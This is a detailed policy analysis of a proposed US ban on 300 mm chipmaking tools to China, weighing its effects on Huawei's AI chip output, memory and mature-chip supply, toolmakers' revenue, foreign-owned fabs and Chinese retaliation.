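Epoch AI and Patel et al. both conclude that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Chinese AI chip output more than SMIC's capacity does. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the US announcing controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

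Chinese companies have been slow to produce HBM. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that CXMT's version was still in early verification in January, delayed partly by pressure to use local suppliers. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high, unless Huawei's unnamed supplier is Chinese.

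Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, see SMIC as the more immediate limit and describe a shortage of processor wafers. The disagreement depends largely on how much SMIC can make. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC will have advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, puts the whole country's output at fewer than 20,000.

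If SMIC made every die in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, Huawei would need about 10,700 wafers a month. That is less than a fifth of the higher capacity figure but more than half of the lower one. If the lower figure is right, Cambricon and Huawei's phone processors could easily use the remaining wafers. Both accounts may also be right for different companies, since Huawei can get SMIC's wafers more easily than a small chip designer can.

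The Chinese government's behaviour suggests that memory matters more. In trade talks in 2025, it asked the United States to relax controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. Huawei's plan to launch a new AI chip early does not remove the memory constraint. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027, and Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum* (2026) reports that this is three quarters early.

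### What the wider ban would add for AI

CXMT needs more DRAM capacity and the equipment to turn DRAM into HBM. A chokepoint ban would already restrict much of both. The House Select Committee on the CCP says the chokepoint list covers lithography, etching, deposition, implantation, heat treatment, cleaning and process control. The list therefore includes tools for making the vertical wires that connect the layers of an HBM stack.

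The committee's description does not mention machines that thin, align and bond finished wafers. To build an HBM stack, a manufacturer grinds DRAM wafers down to tens of micrometres, cuts them into dies and joins the dies in layers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* points out that stacking, bonding and yield could limit China's supply even if its DRAM dies are good enough. Epoch AI finds that current export controls leave most bonding and alignment tools unrestricted.

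Many of these machines handle whole wafers, so a 300 mm rule would cover them if BIS counted packaging equipment as chipmaking tools. Covering them would probably be the wider ban's biggest direct addition to existing limits on China's AI. It would also affect Huawei's plan to stack two layers of processor circuits, a method the company calls LogicFolding. Huawei reports that the method raised transistor density by 54 percent in a 2026 phone chip, and plans to use it in Ascend chips from 2030.

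Chinese companies are already buying the equipment. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in machines for bonding dies to wafers, made 45 percent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half. Other important suppliers include EV Group in Austria and SUSS MicroTec in Germany, so the United States would need cooperation from those countries as well as the Netherlands and Japan.

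BIS could get much the same result by adding bonding machines to the chokepoint list. Under the 300 mm rule, it would not have to identify each new technique before Chinese companies stocked up on the tools, but the rule would also restrict the other 98 percent of production.

Under either ban, China could still get AI computing power by smuggling in HBM, or by buying foreign chips whenever US policy allowed it. But Epoch AI calculates that smuggling ten times China's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would cost over $40 billion and still leave Huawei at about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. McGuire argues that chip controls depend on tool controls, because refusing to sell China AI chips achieves little once it can make its own.

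### Would it come in time?

A ban that began in mid-2027 would probably not end most expansion until late 2028 or 2029. Turning a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor then takes about eight months, compared with three at TSMC for similar nodes, according to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Most of the effect on the supply of AI chips would therefore come in 2029 or later.

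Forecasts of when AI will match human experts range from the next two years to the 2040s. If decisive advances come before 2029, a tool ban will have barely reduced China's computing power by then. Controls on HBM and finished chips would matter more because they take effect at once. Ending foreign servicing of existing machines could also take effect sooner than a ban on new ones.

The ban is much more valuable if the important period is the 2030s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028 using Chinese HBM. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million, which is only 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's expected output for 2028. That growth would require China to process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030, with 30 percent for HBM. A 300 mm ban would make this expansion very difficult unless Chinese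 toolmakers could supply the equipment. A chokepoint ban would have the same effect, at least at first.

Timing also favours the ban in a less obvious way. Epoch AI expects the main constraint on Huawei to start shifting by 2028 from memory supply to the weaker performance of its chips, though memory would still be the slightly larger factor that year. Since SMIC cannot make much denser chips, Huawei would have to compensate with more silicon and more stacking, which both require the tools that a 300 mm rule would withhold.

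### Which chips weapons use

The committee's case for broad controls rests partly on older-node chips. It recommends that BIS automatically add any Chinese company making logic chips at 45 nm or below to the Entity List, because military systems are "critically reliant" on such chips. It cites no source for the threshold. The 300 mm ban is a separate recommendation and would cover older nodes, back to about 90 nm.

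No public inventory lists the process nodes used for chips in Chinese weapons, but American military and space electronics show how widely nodes can vary. The RAD750, a radiation-resistant processor common on American spacecraft, was made at 250 and 150 nm, and its successor, the RAD5545, is made at 45 nm. Designers of weapons and satellites often prefer older chips because they are proven and durable, and a system can stay in service for decades after its parts are chosen.

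Newer chips have different military uses, which McGuire says include autonomous systems and the simulation of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. According to the committee, the Chinese armed forces published nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices in 2023 and 2024, and companies outside the traditional defence industry won most of the contracts. The military uses depend largely on the same AI chips as civilian data centres, so a ban would affect both in the same way and at the same time.

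For the chips inside weapons, the difficulty is volume. Suppose China builds 100,000 missiles and large drones a year, and each needs 100 chips of 50 mm² from 300 mm wafers. One wafer holds about 1,319 such chips, and at a yield of 80 percent about 1,055 work. The whole programme would need

100,000 × 100 ÷ 1,055 ≈ 9,500 wafers a year

or about 800 a month, 0.03 percent of China's 300 mm capacity. A single plant the size of SMIC's planned Shanghai fab, at 100,000 wafers a month, could make a ten-year supply in one month. Properly packed chips keep for many years, so the armed forces could store them.

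A war fought with cheap drones would need more chips. Building ten million drones a year, with 100 chips each, would take about 79,000 wafers a month, or 3.3 percent of China's capacity. China can already make that many, and the government could put military orders first.

A ban on new tools would therefore do almost nothing to keep mature chips out of Chinese weapons. The committee's better arguments for extending controls back to 45 nm are indirect. Fabs at 28 nm have many of the machines needed for 7 nm production, so limiting these fabs also limits how much capacity China could convert to 7 nm. The committee also worries that China will supply chips to Russia and that American and allied forces will come to depend on Chinese ones. A chokepoint ban would limit conversion nearly as well, because its list includes the older immersion scanners. Extending controls from 45 nm to 90 nm would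 do very little more to restrict Chinese weapons.

### China's share of mature chips

The 300 mm proposal has its clearest purpose in mature chips. McGuire argues that withholding tools is the only way to stall the growth of China's capacity. Estimates of that capacity vary:

| Source | What it counts | Share around 2023 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Mature chips made in China | 34% | 47% by 2027 |
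| Rhodium Group | China's share of mature chip production; projection for capacity | 31% | 39% by 2027 |
| CSIS | Chinese companies, 28 to 65 nm | About 27% | Larger by 2030, but uncertain |
| CSIS | Chinese companies, 90 to 180 nm | About 20% | Larger by 2030, but uncertain |

The second row comes from Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice*, which uses TrendForce's projection. The last two come from CSIS's *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China*, by the technology analyst Paul Triolo. Much of the difference is probably because some sources include foreign-owned plants in China and others don't. Bloomberg's more recent estimate of over 40 percent by the early 2030s makes McGuire's 47 percent by 2027 look too high, though the two may count different fabs.

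A ban could not slow construction soon enough to have much effect on whether either projection for 2027 comes true. It would also leave existing fabs in place. If China's capacity stopped growing once it reached 39 percent of the world total, and capacity elsewhere grew by 5 percent a year, China would still have about 33 percent five years later.

In theory, the wider rule would add most here, because it covers the dry scanners that 65 and 90 nm production lines use. McGuire says the chokepoint list already includes all DUV lithography tools, but the committee mentions only immersion scanners. If the committee is right, a chokepoint ban would leave dry scanners available. It would still block many of the etching, deposition and inspection tools these lines need, so restricting dry scanners as well would matter mainly once Chinese toolmakers could supply those other tools.

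### Is China building too much?

The projections reflect a fear that Chinese chipmakers will build more capacity than the market needs, sell below cost and drive out foreign competitors, as happened with solar panels. Rhodium Group counts more than $150 billion in Chinese state support for chips over a decade. Planned Chinese expansion totalled about 4 million wafers a month in 200 mm equivalents, compared with 3.3 million in the rest of the world. Chinese contract chipmakers were also investing far more relative to their sales than foreign ones.

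Triolo argues that the comparison with solar panels is wrong. Mature chips are many separate products, and spare capacity for display chips cannot relieve a shortage of chips for car brakes. Most of the new Chinese fabs are contract manufacturers, which make chips to order instead of building up unsold stock, and they sell mainly within China. SMIC used nearly 80 percent of its capacity for Chinese customers, up from about 40 percent five years earlier. According to an unpublished industry study that Triolo saw, Chinese fabs could cover about 90 percent of domestic demand by 2030, up from 37 percent in 2020, which would still leave no overall surplus.

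That last argument has three weaknesses. If Chinese fabs supply 90 percent of a market that foreign companies used to supply, those companies lose sales even if China exports nothing. Triolo's average could also hide a surplus in particular chips. And building to order does not prevent price wars, since contract chipmakers can cut prices to win orders. Rhodium Group cites a report that SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip cut prices this way around the end of 2023, and that foreign competitors responded with cuts of 10 to 30 percent.

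Rhodium Group nevertheless found the evidence for overcapacity inconclusive. A healthy fab runs at about 80 percent of capacity, and the Chinese companies' utilisation rates were moving towards the world average. Rhodium considered some chips more vulnerable than others. A customer can replace a simple power or analogue chip fairly easily, but changing a microcontroller may mean rewriting software and retesting the product.

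Newer figures are further evidence against a glut. In August 2026 SMIC reported using 93.7 percent of its capacity and Hua Hong reported using 102.8 percent, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). Demand for the mature chips that support AI processors was higher than SMIC expected. DIGITIMES had reported in March that full order books for some of SMIC's mature chips were pushing prices up. These reports are hard to reconcile with dumping in 2026, but they cover only two companies during an AI boom, and fabs planned during a shortage often open after it ends.

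Full fabs also do not reduce dependence. A carmaker that relies on a Chinese chip is just as exposed if the chip sells at a fair price. Rhodium Group notes that shipments of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, to the United States and the Netherlands fell to zero after China imposed export controls on them. In October 2025 China also blocked exports of chips from Nexperia, a Dutch company with Chinese owners, and carmakers soon ran short. Nexperia made most of those chips on smaller wafers in Europe and only packaged them in China, so a ban on 300 mm tools would not have prevented the shortage.

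### Tariffs and purchasing rules

Governments that want to reduce dependence on Chinese chips can also discourage companies from buying them, most simply with a tariff. The American tariff on Chinese chips was 25 percent when Rhodium Group wrote, and rose to 50 percent in January 2025. But most Chinese chips that reach the United States arrive inside other products, so a tariff on separate chips does not apply to them. Even a tariff that did might change little. A 50 percent duty on a $1 chip in a $500 appliance adds 50 cents, or 0.1 percent of the price.

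The United States could instead tax the whole product if it contains a Chinese chip. This would give manufacturers a strong reason to switch to chips made elsewhere. But importers would have to trace every chip through several layers of suppliers, and consumers would pay more until other fabs had enough capacity to fill the orders.

Purchasing rules are narrower. Starting in December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023 will forbid federal agencies to buy products containing chips from major Chinese makers. Where critical systems are involved, it also restricts purchases from companies that use such chips. These rules address the risk to American forces directly, and sooner than a tool ban could. They do not protect private carmakers or hospitals, though the government could extend similar rules to critical infrastructure.

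| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on 300 mm tools | Growth of Chinese capacity, for all customers | Slow; leaves existing fabs and chips from smaller wafers |
| Tariff on chips | Price of chips imported separately | Misses chips inside other products |
| Tariff on products with Chinese chips | Price of the finished product | Hard to trace; raises consumer prices |
| Federal purchasing rule | What the government and its suppliers buy | Leaves most private buyers out |

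All the measures aimed at buyers depend on an alternative supply of chips, and companies have little reason to build mature fabs elsewhere if they expect China to undercut them. A tool ban would have the advantage of limiting future Chinese competition in every market, including countries without tariffs. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, predicted in 2022 that if China were shut out, "the fabs would be built somewhere else". Governments could also subsidise fabs outside China or guarantee them orders, without restricting any tools.

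## Costs, retaliation and foreign-owned fabs in China

A ban on 300 mm tools would end most of the toolmakers' business in China, which bought more of their machines in 2024 than any other country. It would also affect the plants that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC run there and give the Chinese government a reason to retaliate. Tariffs, purchasing rules and subsidies would leave the toolmakers free to sell to China.

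### What the toolmakers earn in China

The toolmakers' revenue from China was $38 billion in fiscal 2024, or 39 percent of their total. The table breaks this down by company, using data from the House Select Committee on the CCP and the companies' accounts, and adds a later figure for each company. The later figures for KLA and Tokyo Electron predate the strongest part of the AI boom.

| Toolmaker | China revenue, fiscal 2024 | Share of its total | Later figure |
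|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | About $11.6 billion | 36% | 33% in 2025; about 20% expected in 2026, or up to $9 billion |
| Applied Materials | About $10.1 billion | 37% | $2.5 billion, 28%, in the quarter to 26 July 2026 |
| Lam Research | About $6.3 billion | 42% | $2.9 billion, 35%, in the quarter to 27 September 2026 |
| Tokyo Electron | About $5.8 billion | 44% | About two-fifths in the year to March 2025 |
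| KLA | About $4.2 billion | 43% | About a third in the year to June 2025 |

China's share of these companies' revenue has fallen mainly because sales elsewhere have grown. Applied Materials' *Form 8-K* (2026) shows almost the same Chinese revenue in the July quarter as a year earlier, while revenue from all other countries rose by 39 percent. Lam's Chinese revenue rose by about 27 percent in the year to September, while China's share of its revenue fell from 43 to 35 percent, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026) and The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip equipment*.

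Both companies say existing controls have already reduced their sales. Gary Dickerson, Applied's chief executive, told investors in November 2025 that rule changes had shrunk the part of the Chinese market the company could reach, according to MarketBeat (2025). The Next Web reported that Applied expected to lose $600 million to $710 million of Chinese revenue in fiscal 2026 as a result. That is about 2 percent of the company's total revenue for that year, which was $34.45 billion (Kwon, 2026, *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑*).

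None of the five companies publishes its Chinese sales of 300 mm tools separately. Applied has moved its 200 mm equipment business into its main tool division, so its accounts no longer separate 200 mm sales from 300 mm sales. A rough estimate can start from Applied's revenue, about a fifth of which comes from services and spare parts. If that share holds for all five companies in China, they sold about $30 billion of machines there in 2024. If 5 to 15 percent of that was for smaller wafers, 300 mm tools brought in $26 billion to $29 billion. A ban that also stopped parts and servicing for 300 mm machines would affect $32 billion to $36 billion of sales.

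Some of this money comes from foreign-owned fabs, which a ban might exempt. The committee found that Chinese state-owned companies supplied 69 percent of the toolmakers' 2024 revenue from China. The other 31 percent, about $12 billion, came from private Chinese companies and foreign companies combined, so exempting foreign-owned fabs would preserve less than $12 billion of that revenue.

### From lost sales to smaller research budgets

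The industry's main objection is that losing the Chinese market would shrink toolmakers' research budgets, slow their next generation of tools and let competitors catch up. The United States would then have less to withhold in any later dispute. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment of the controls, warned that lost market share "could well undermine the competitiveness" of American companies over time.

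The first step of the argument is sound, because research spending follows revenue. Applied spent $1.10 billion on research in the July 2026 quarter, up from $0.90 billion a year earlier, which was about 12 percent of revenue in both quarters.

But research budgets have grown a great deal since the broad controls of October 2022. Applied spent about $2.8 billion on research in fiscal 2022 and more than $3 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. ASML's research spending rose from about €3.3 billion in 2022 to €4.3 billion in 2024. For the first part of this period, though, the growth is weak evidence of how a ban would affect research budgets, because Chinese customers were buying more tools every year.

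The past year is a better test because demand from AI has made China less important. Applied's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 rose by 53 percent to $10.41 billion, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). The increase of about $3.6 billion exceeded Applied's total sales in China the quarter before. Lam, too, is adding research capacity by building a laboratory in Oregon.

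The table uses Applied's July accounts to estimate roughly how losing all its sales in China would affect the company. It assumes that those sales are as profitable as the rest, that manufacturing costs fall in proportion to sales, and that spending on research and overheads stays at its actual level.

| Applied Materials, one quarter | Actual | No sales to China | No sales to China, and 30% fewer elsewhere |
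|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $9.1 billion | $6.6 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Research spending | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Research as a share of revenue | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Operating profit | $3.1 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.8 billion |

Applied could therefore lose its sales in China, suffer a serious slump elsewhere and still pay for all its research. Its profit would fall further than this at first, because it couldn't close factories as fast as it lost orders. It might also cut research to protect its profit. In the July quarter it returned $860 million to shareholders, and managers under pressure could keep up those payments and delay a new machine. The government could reduce that temptation with research grants or tax credits.

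The bigger worry is that toolmakers would lose China just before a slump like that of 2023, when Chinese orders kept their factories busy. After a ban, no remaining buyer would be large enough to make up for such a drop in demand. The effect would also vary by company. Lam still earns more than a third of its revenue in China, and some smaller Japanese specialists depend on China at least as heavily and have fewer other products to sell.

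Toolmakers depend little on Chinese fabs for knowledge. They develop new machines with the most advanced chipmakers, and existing controls keep those machines out of China. Applied's new research centre in Silicon Valley has 15 partnerships, including with Intel and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia, according to Kwon.

### Would the orders move elsewhere?

Some executives have predicted that sales in other countries would replace those lost in China. Peter Wennink of ASML said so in 2022. Around the same time, KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, was asked whether the controls made the company worry about investment in Chinese fabs. He said "it doesn't matter that much", because customers who stayed out of China would invest elsewhere to meet the same demand.

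This argument is convincing for a company like Samsung, which serves a world market and can choose where to build its fabs, but less so for Chinese state-owned companies. The Chinese government wants fabs in China for security as well as profit, and it pays for some that a commercial company would not build. If a ban stopped one of these fabs, nobody would have a commercial reason to build it in another country. The toolmakers get 69 percent of their Chinese revenue from state-owned customers, so they should expect to recover only part of their Chinese revenue.

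For now, however, toolmakers have more orders than they can fill, so they could sell a machine refused to a Chinese fab to the next customer in the queue, and their losses would be small as long as the queue lasted. But different chips need different tools, and a South Korean maker of high-bandwidth memory has no use for the dry scanner that a Chinese 65 nm plant had ordered.

### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China

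A rule based on wafer size would apply to foreign-owned fabs in China as well as Chinese-owned ones. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, and TSMC makes 16 nm and 28 nm logic chips in Nanjing, all on 300 mm wafers. The Taiwanese company UMC has a 300 mm fab in Xiamen. TSMC's older plant in Shanghai uses 200 mm wafers, so the rule would not affect it.

The memory plants matter most to the rest of the world. Industry estimates usually attribute 30 to 40 percent of Samsung's NAND output to Xi'an and a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM output to Wuxi. Each company makes about a third of the world's supply of that chip, so Xi'an probably produces roughly a tenth of the world's NAND and Wuxi roughly a tenth of its DRAM. Dalian adds a few percent more NAND.

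BIS now licenses American tools for the Chinese fabs of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC to keep them running, not to expand or upgrade them. For 2026 the US government reportedly gave the three companies approvals covering a full year of shipments, so they need new ones for 2027. The 300 mm proposal would also cut them off from Dutch and Japanese tools, most of which they can still buy without US approval.

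Because the committee proposes no exemption for foreign-owned fabs, each company would have to overcome the presumption of denial every time it applied for a licence. Without new tools, the memory plants would keep working for years but become less competitive. A NAND plant that could not add layers to its chips would eventually make them at a higher cost than its owner's plants in South Korea, and the owner would have little reason to keep it open.

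The committee also recommends that BIS stop any fab in the world that uses American or allied tools from also using Chinese ones, which would make matters worse for foreign-owned fabs in China. Samsung could then lose access to foreign machines for its Xi'an fab under the wafer-size rule, and risk its remaining supply of American parts if it bought Chinese machines instead. Samsung and SK Hynix already seem to be preparing for tighter controls. They are reportedly replacing some Chinese-made tools with South Korean and American ones (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*).

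An exemption like the one in the March draft of the MATCH Act would fix most of this. For a 300 mm ban it would have to settle several further points:

- whether it covers upgrades, or only parts and like-for-like replacements
- whether it covers Dutch and Japanese tools as well as American ones
- how large a Chinese partner's stake can be before a joint venture stops counting as foreign
- what happens to the machines if the owner sells the fab

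The last point matters most for security. A whole fab can be sold, as when Intel sold its Dalian plant to SK Hynix. If Samsung later sold Xi'an to a Chinese buyer, the buyer would get thousands of machines that it could not have imported. BIS could require a licence for any such sale, but it would have trouble enforcing a refusal inside China. An exemption would also mean that exporters again had to establish who the customer is, which a wafer-size test was supposed to make unnecessary.

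Allowing upgrades would help South Korea and keep memory cheaper for everyone. It would also continue to bring advanced tools into China, where local engineers work on them. A compromise would let the owners replace worn machines and add layers, but not process more wafers. All three companies accepted limits on expanding their Chinese capacity when they took American subsidies for plants in the United States, so they should find this kind of cap easy to accept.

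### How China has retaliated

The Chinese government's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and produces almost all its gallium. The government can also restrict foreign companies' sales in China, withhold approval for their mergers and block exports of finished chips, as it did with Nexperia's. The table lists its main responses since 2023.

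| Date | What came before | Chinese response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to August 2023 | US controls of October 2022; Dutch and Japanese lists | Barred operators of key infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips; required licences for gallium and germanium; did not approve Intel's $5.4 billion purchase of Tower Semiconductor | Intel dropped the purchase |
| December 2024 | New US controls on tools and high-bandwidth memory | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended the ban for a year from November 2025, but kept the licences |
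| April 2025 | US tariffs | Restricted seven rare earths | Partly suspended the restrictions in November 2025 |
| October 2025 | The US Affiliates Rule | Announced licences for foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths | Both governments suspended their rules in November 2025 |
| April 2026 | A House committee's approval of the MATCH Act | Promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies | Announced no specific measure at the time |

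China's first responses were slow and fairly mild. The Micron decision came seven months after the US controls of October 2022. In December 2024, China banned mineral exports a day after the new US rules. It went furthest with its rare-earth rules of October 2025, in which it copied the American foreign direct product rule by claiming authority over goods made outside China. It also singled out advanced chips and the tools that make them for closer review.

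The October 2025 episode is the best evidence that retaliation can work. The United States suspended an export control, the Affiliates Rule, within about six weeks and has since extended the suspension into January 2027. The two governments were also negotiating over tariffs and other matters, so China's mineral restrictions may not have been decisive. But a 300 mm ban would harm China far more than the Affiliates Rule would, and the Chinese government would probably respond at least as strongly.

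China also has a broader legal basis for retaliating than it had in 2025. In April 2026 its cabinet issued regulations on supply-chain security, which The Next Web describes as a single framework involving more than 15 agencies. They authorise legal action against companies that the government considers harmful to Chinese supply chains. Samsung might then face a penalty in China for obeying an American rule or in the United States for breaking it.

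Toolmakers could probably withstand a mineral embargo for some time. A scanner uses rare-earth magnets in the motors that move its wafers, but ASML makes only a few hundred scanners a year and could stockpile enough magnets to last a long time. Makers of cars, wind turbines and weapons use far more. An embargo would therefore mostly hurt industries that have nothing to do with chipmaking tools, rather than the companies whose sales the export ban stopped, and those industries would complain to their governments.

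Retaliation also has limits. A mineral embargo raises prices, which gives mining and refining companies elsewhere a reason to invest, and each new embargo makes buyers less willing to rely on China again. The committee warns that Beijing can threaten the toolmakers' short-term growth because they sell so much in China, but a ban would remove that threat by ending those sales. Minerals would still be a problem in the meantime, because China can stop a shipment in days, while a new refinery takes years to build.

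### What could happen to chip prices

Buyers of mature chips would face a slower problem. Chinese fabs have supplied much of the recent growth in capacity, and a ban would end most of that growth within about two years. If world demand grows by a rate *d* each year and China's share of capacity is *s*, fabs elsewhere would have to grow by

*d* ÷ (1 − *s*)

to keep up. With demand growing by 5 percent a year and China's share at 39 percent, that comes to about 8 percent a year.

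If fabs elsewhere grew by only 5 percent, world supply would be about 5 percent short of demand after three years. The effect on prices would depend on how readily buyers use fewer chips and fabs produce more when prices rise:

price increase ≈ shortfall ÷ (responsiveness of demand + responsiveness of supply)

Demand and supply both respond little to price in the short run, because a carmaker can't leave out the chip that controls the brakes and a fab at full capacity can't quickly add machines. If their combined elasticity is 0.5, meaning a 10 percent price rise closes a 5 percent gap between them, mature chips would cost about 11 percent more.

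Most buyers could afford the price increase. A car with $600 of mature chips would cost about $66 more to make. The serious danger is a shortage of particular parts, as in 2021, when carmakers worldwide failed to build millions of vehicles because they lacked chips that often cost a few dollars or less.

Foreign buyers might suffer first even though Chinese fabs sell mainly at home. The Chinese government could tell those fabs to serve domestic customers before foreign ones. Chinese companies that still couldn't get enough chips would then order from fabs in Taiwan, Europe or the United States, and compete with the existing customers there.

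SMIC and Hua Hong were already running at or near full capacity in August 2026, so a ban announced now would begin in a tight market. But fabs elsewhere would have time to respond, because Chinese companies could keep installing the machines they had in storage. A new mature-chip fab takes roughly two to three years to build and equip, and the ban would leave more new and used tools for fabs outside China. It would also reduce the fear of Chinese competition that discourages investment in these fabs, but not if investors thought the next administration might trade the ban away.

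Memory would be more sensitive. If the ban covered the South Korean-owned plants in China and they eventually closed, the world would lose roughly a tenth of its DRAM and more than a tenth of its NAND. By the same formula, a 10 percent shortfall would raise prices by about 20 percent. Samsung and SK Hynix could avoid much of this by adding capacity at home before those plants closed, but they would have to duplicate factories that already work.

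### Are the costs bearable?

Supporters of the ban reply that the toolmakers will lose much of the Chinese market whatever the United States does. The Next Web cites an estimate that China's requirement that fabs buy half of their tools from local suppliers threatens $18 billion a year of American sales. It is hard to dispute that the rule will reduce those sales, but the estimate looks too high for the near term, since the three American toolmakers sold only about $21 billion of tools and services in China in 2024 and the rule leaves half of each fab's purchases open to foreign suppliers.

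If Chinese toolmakers raised their share of the home market from 23 percent by five percentage points a year, and the market stayed at Yole Group's figure of $46.7 billion, foreign companies would sell about $145 billion of tools in China over five years, compared with $180 billion if their share held steady. A complete ban would therefore cost them about $145 billion in sales. If sales to customers elsewhere replaced 60 percent of that, the net loss would be about $58 billion, or just under $12 billion a year. That is about 12 percent of what the five toolmakers earned worldwide in 2024, and a smaller share of what they earn now.

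The estimate depends most on the assumption that customers elsewhere would replace 60 percent of the lost sales. If they replaced only 20 percent, the net loss would double to about $23 billion a year. The toolmakers' order books would help show which figure is closer. If customers outside China have already ordered everything the companies can build through 2028, a ban in 2027 would cost the companies little at first. But if many of those orders are for AI fabs that chipmakers could cancel, the losses could come suddenly.

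Research spending would be at risk only in a deep slump. On the assumptions used for Applied, the company could pay for its research from current earnings unless sales outside China fell by more than about 55 percent. World tool sales fell by nearly half in 2009, the worst year in recent decades. A company could get through one such year on its savings, but it would probably cut research well before it ran out of money.

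The price rise for chip buyers depends largely on how fast mature capacity grows outside China. New fab orders that expand it by 8 percent a year would prevent most of the rise, but 5 percent would not. The harm from retaliation depends largely on how long manufacturers' stocks of gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets would last relative to the time suppliers outside China need to replace Chinese supplies. Governments can increase those stocks before a ban begins, at a cost that is small compared with the toolmakers' lost sales.
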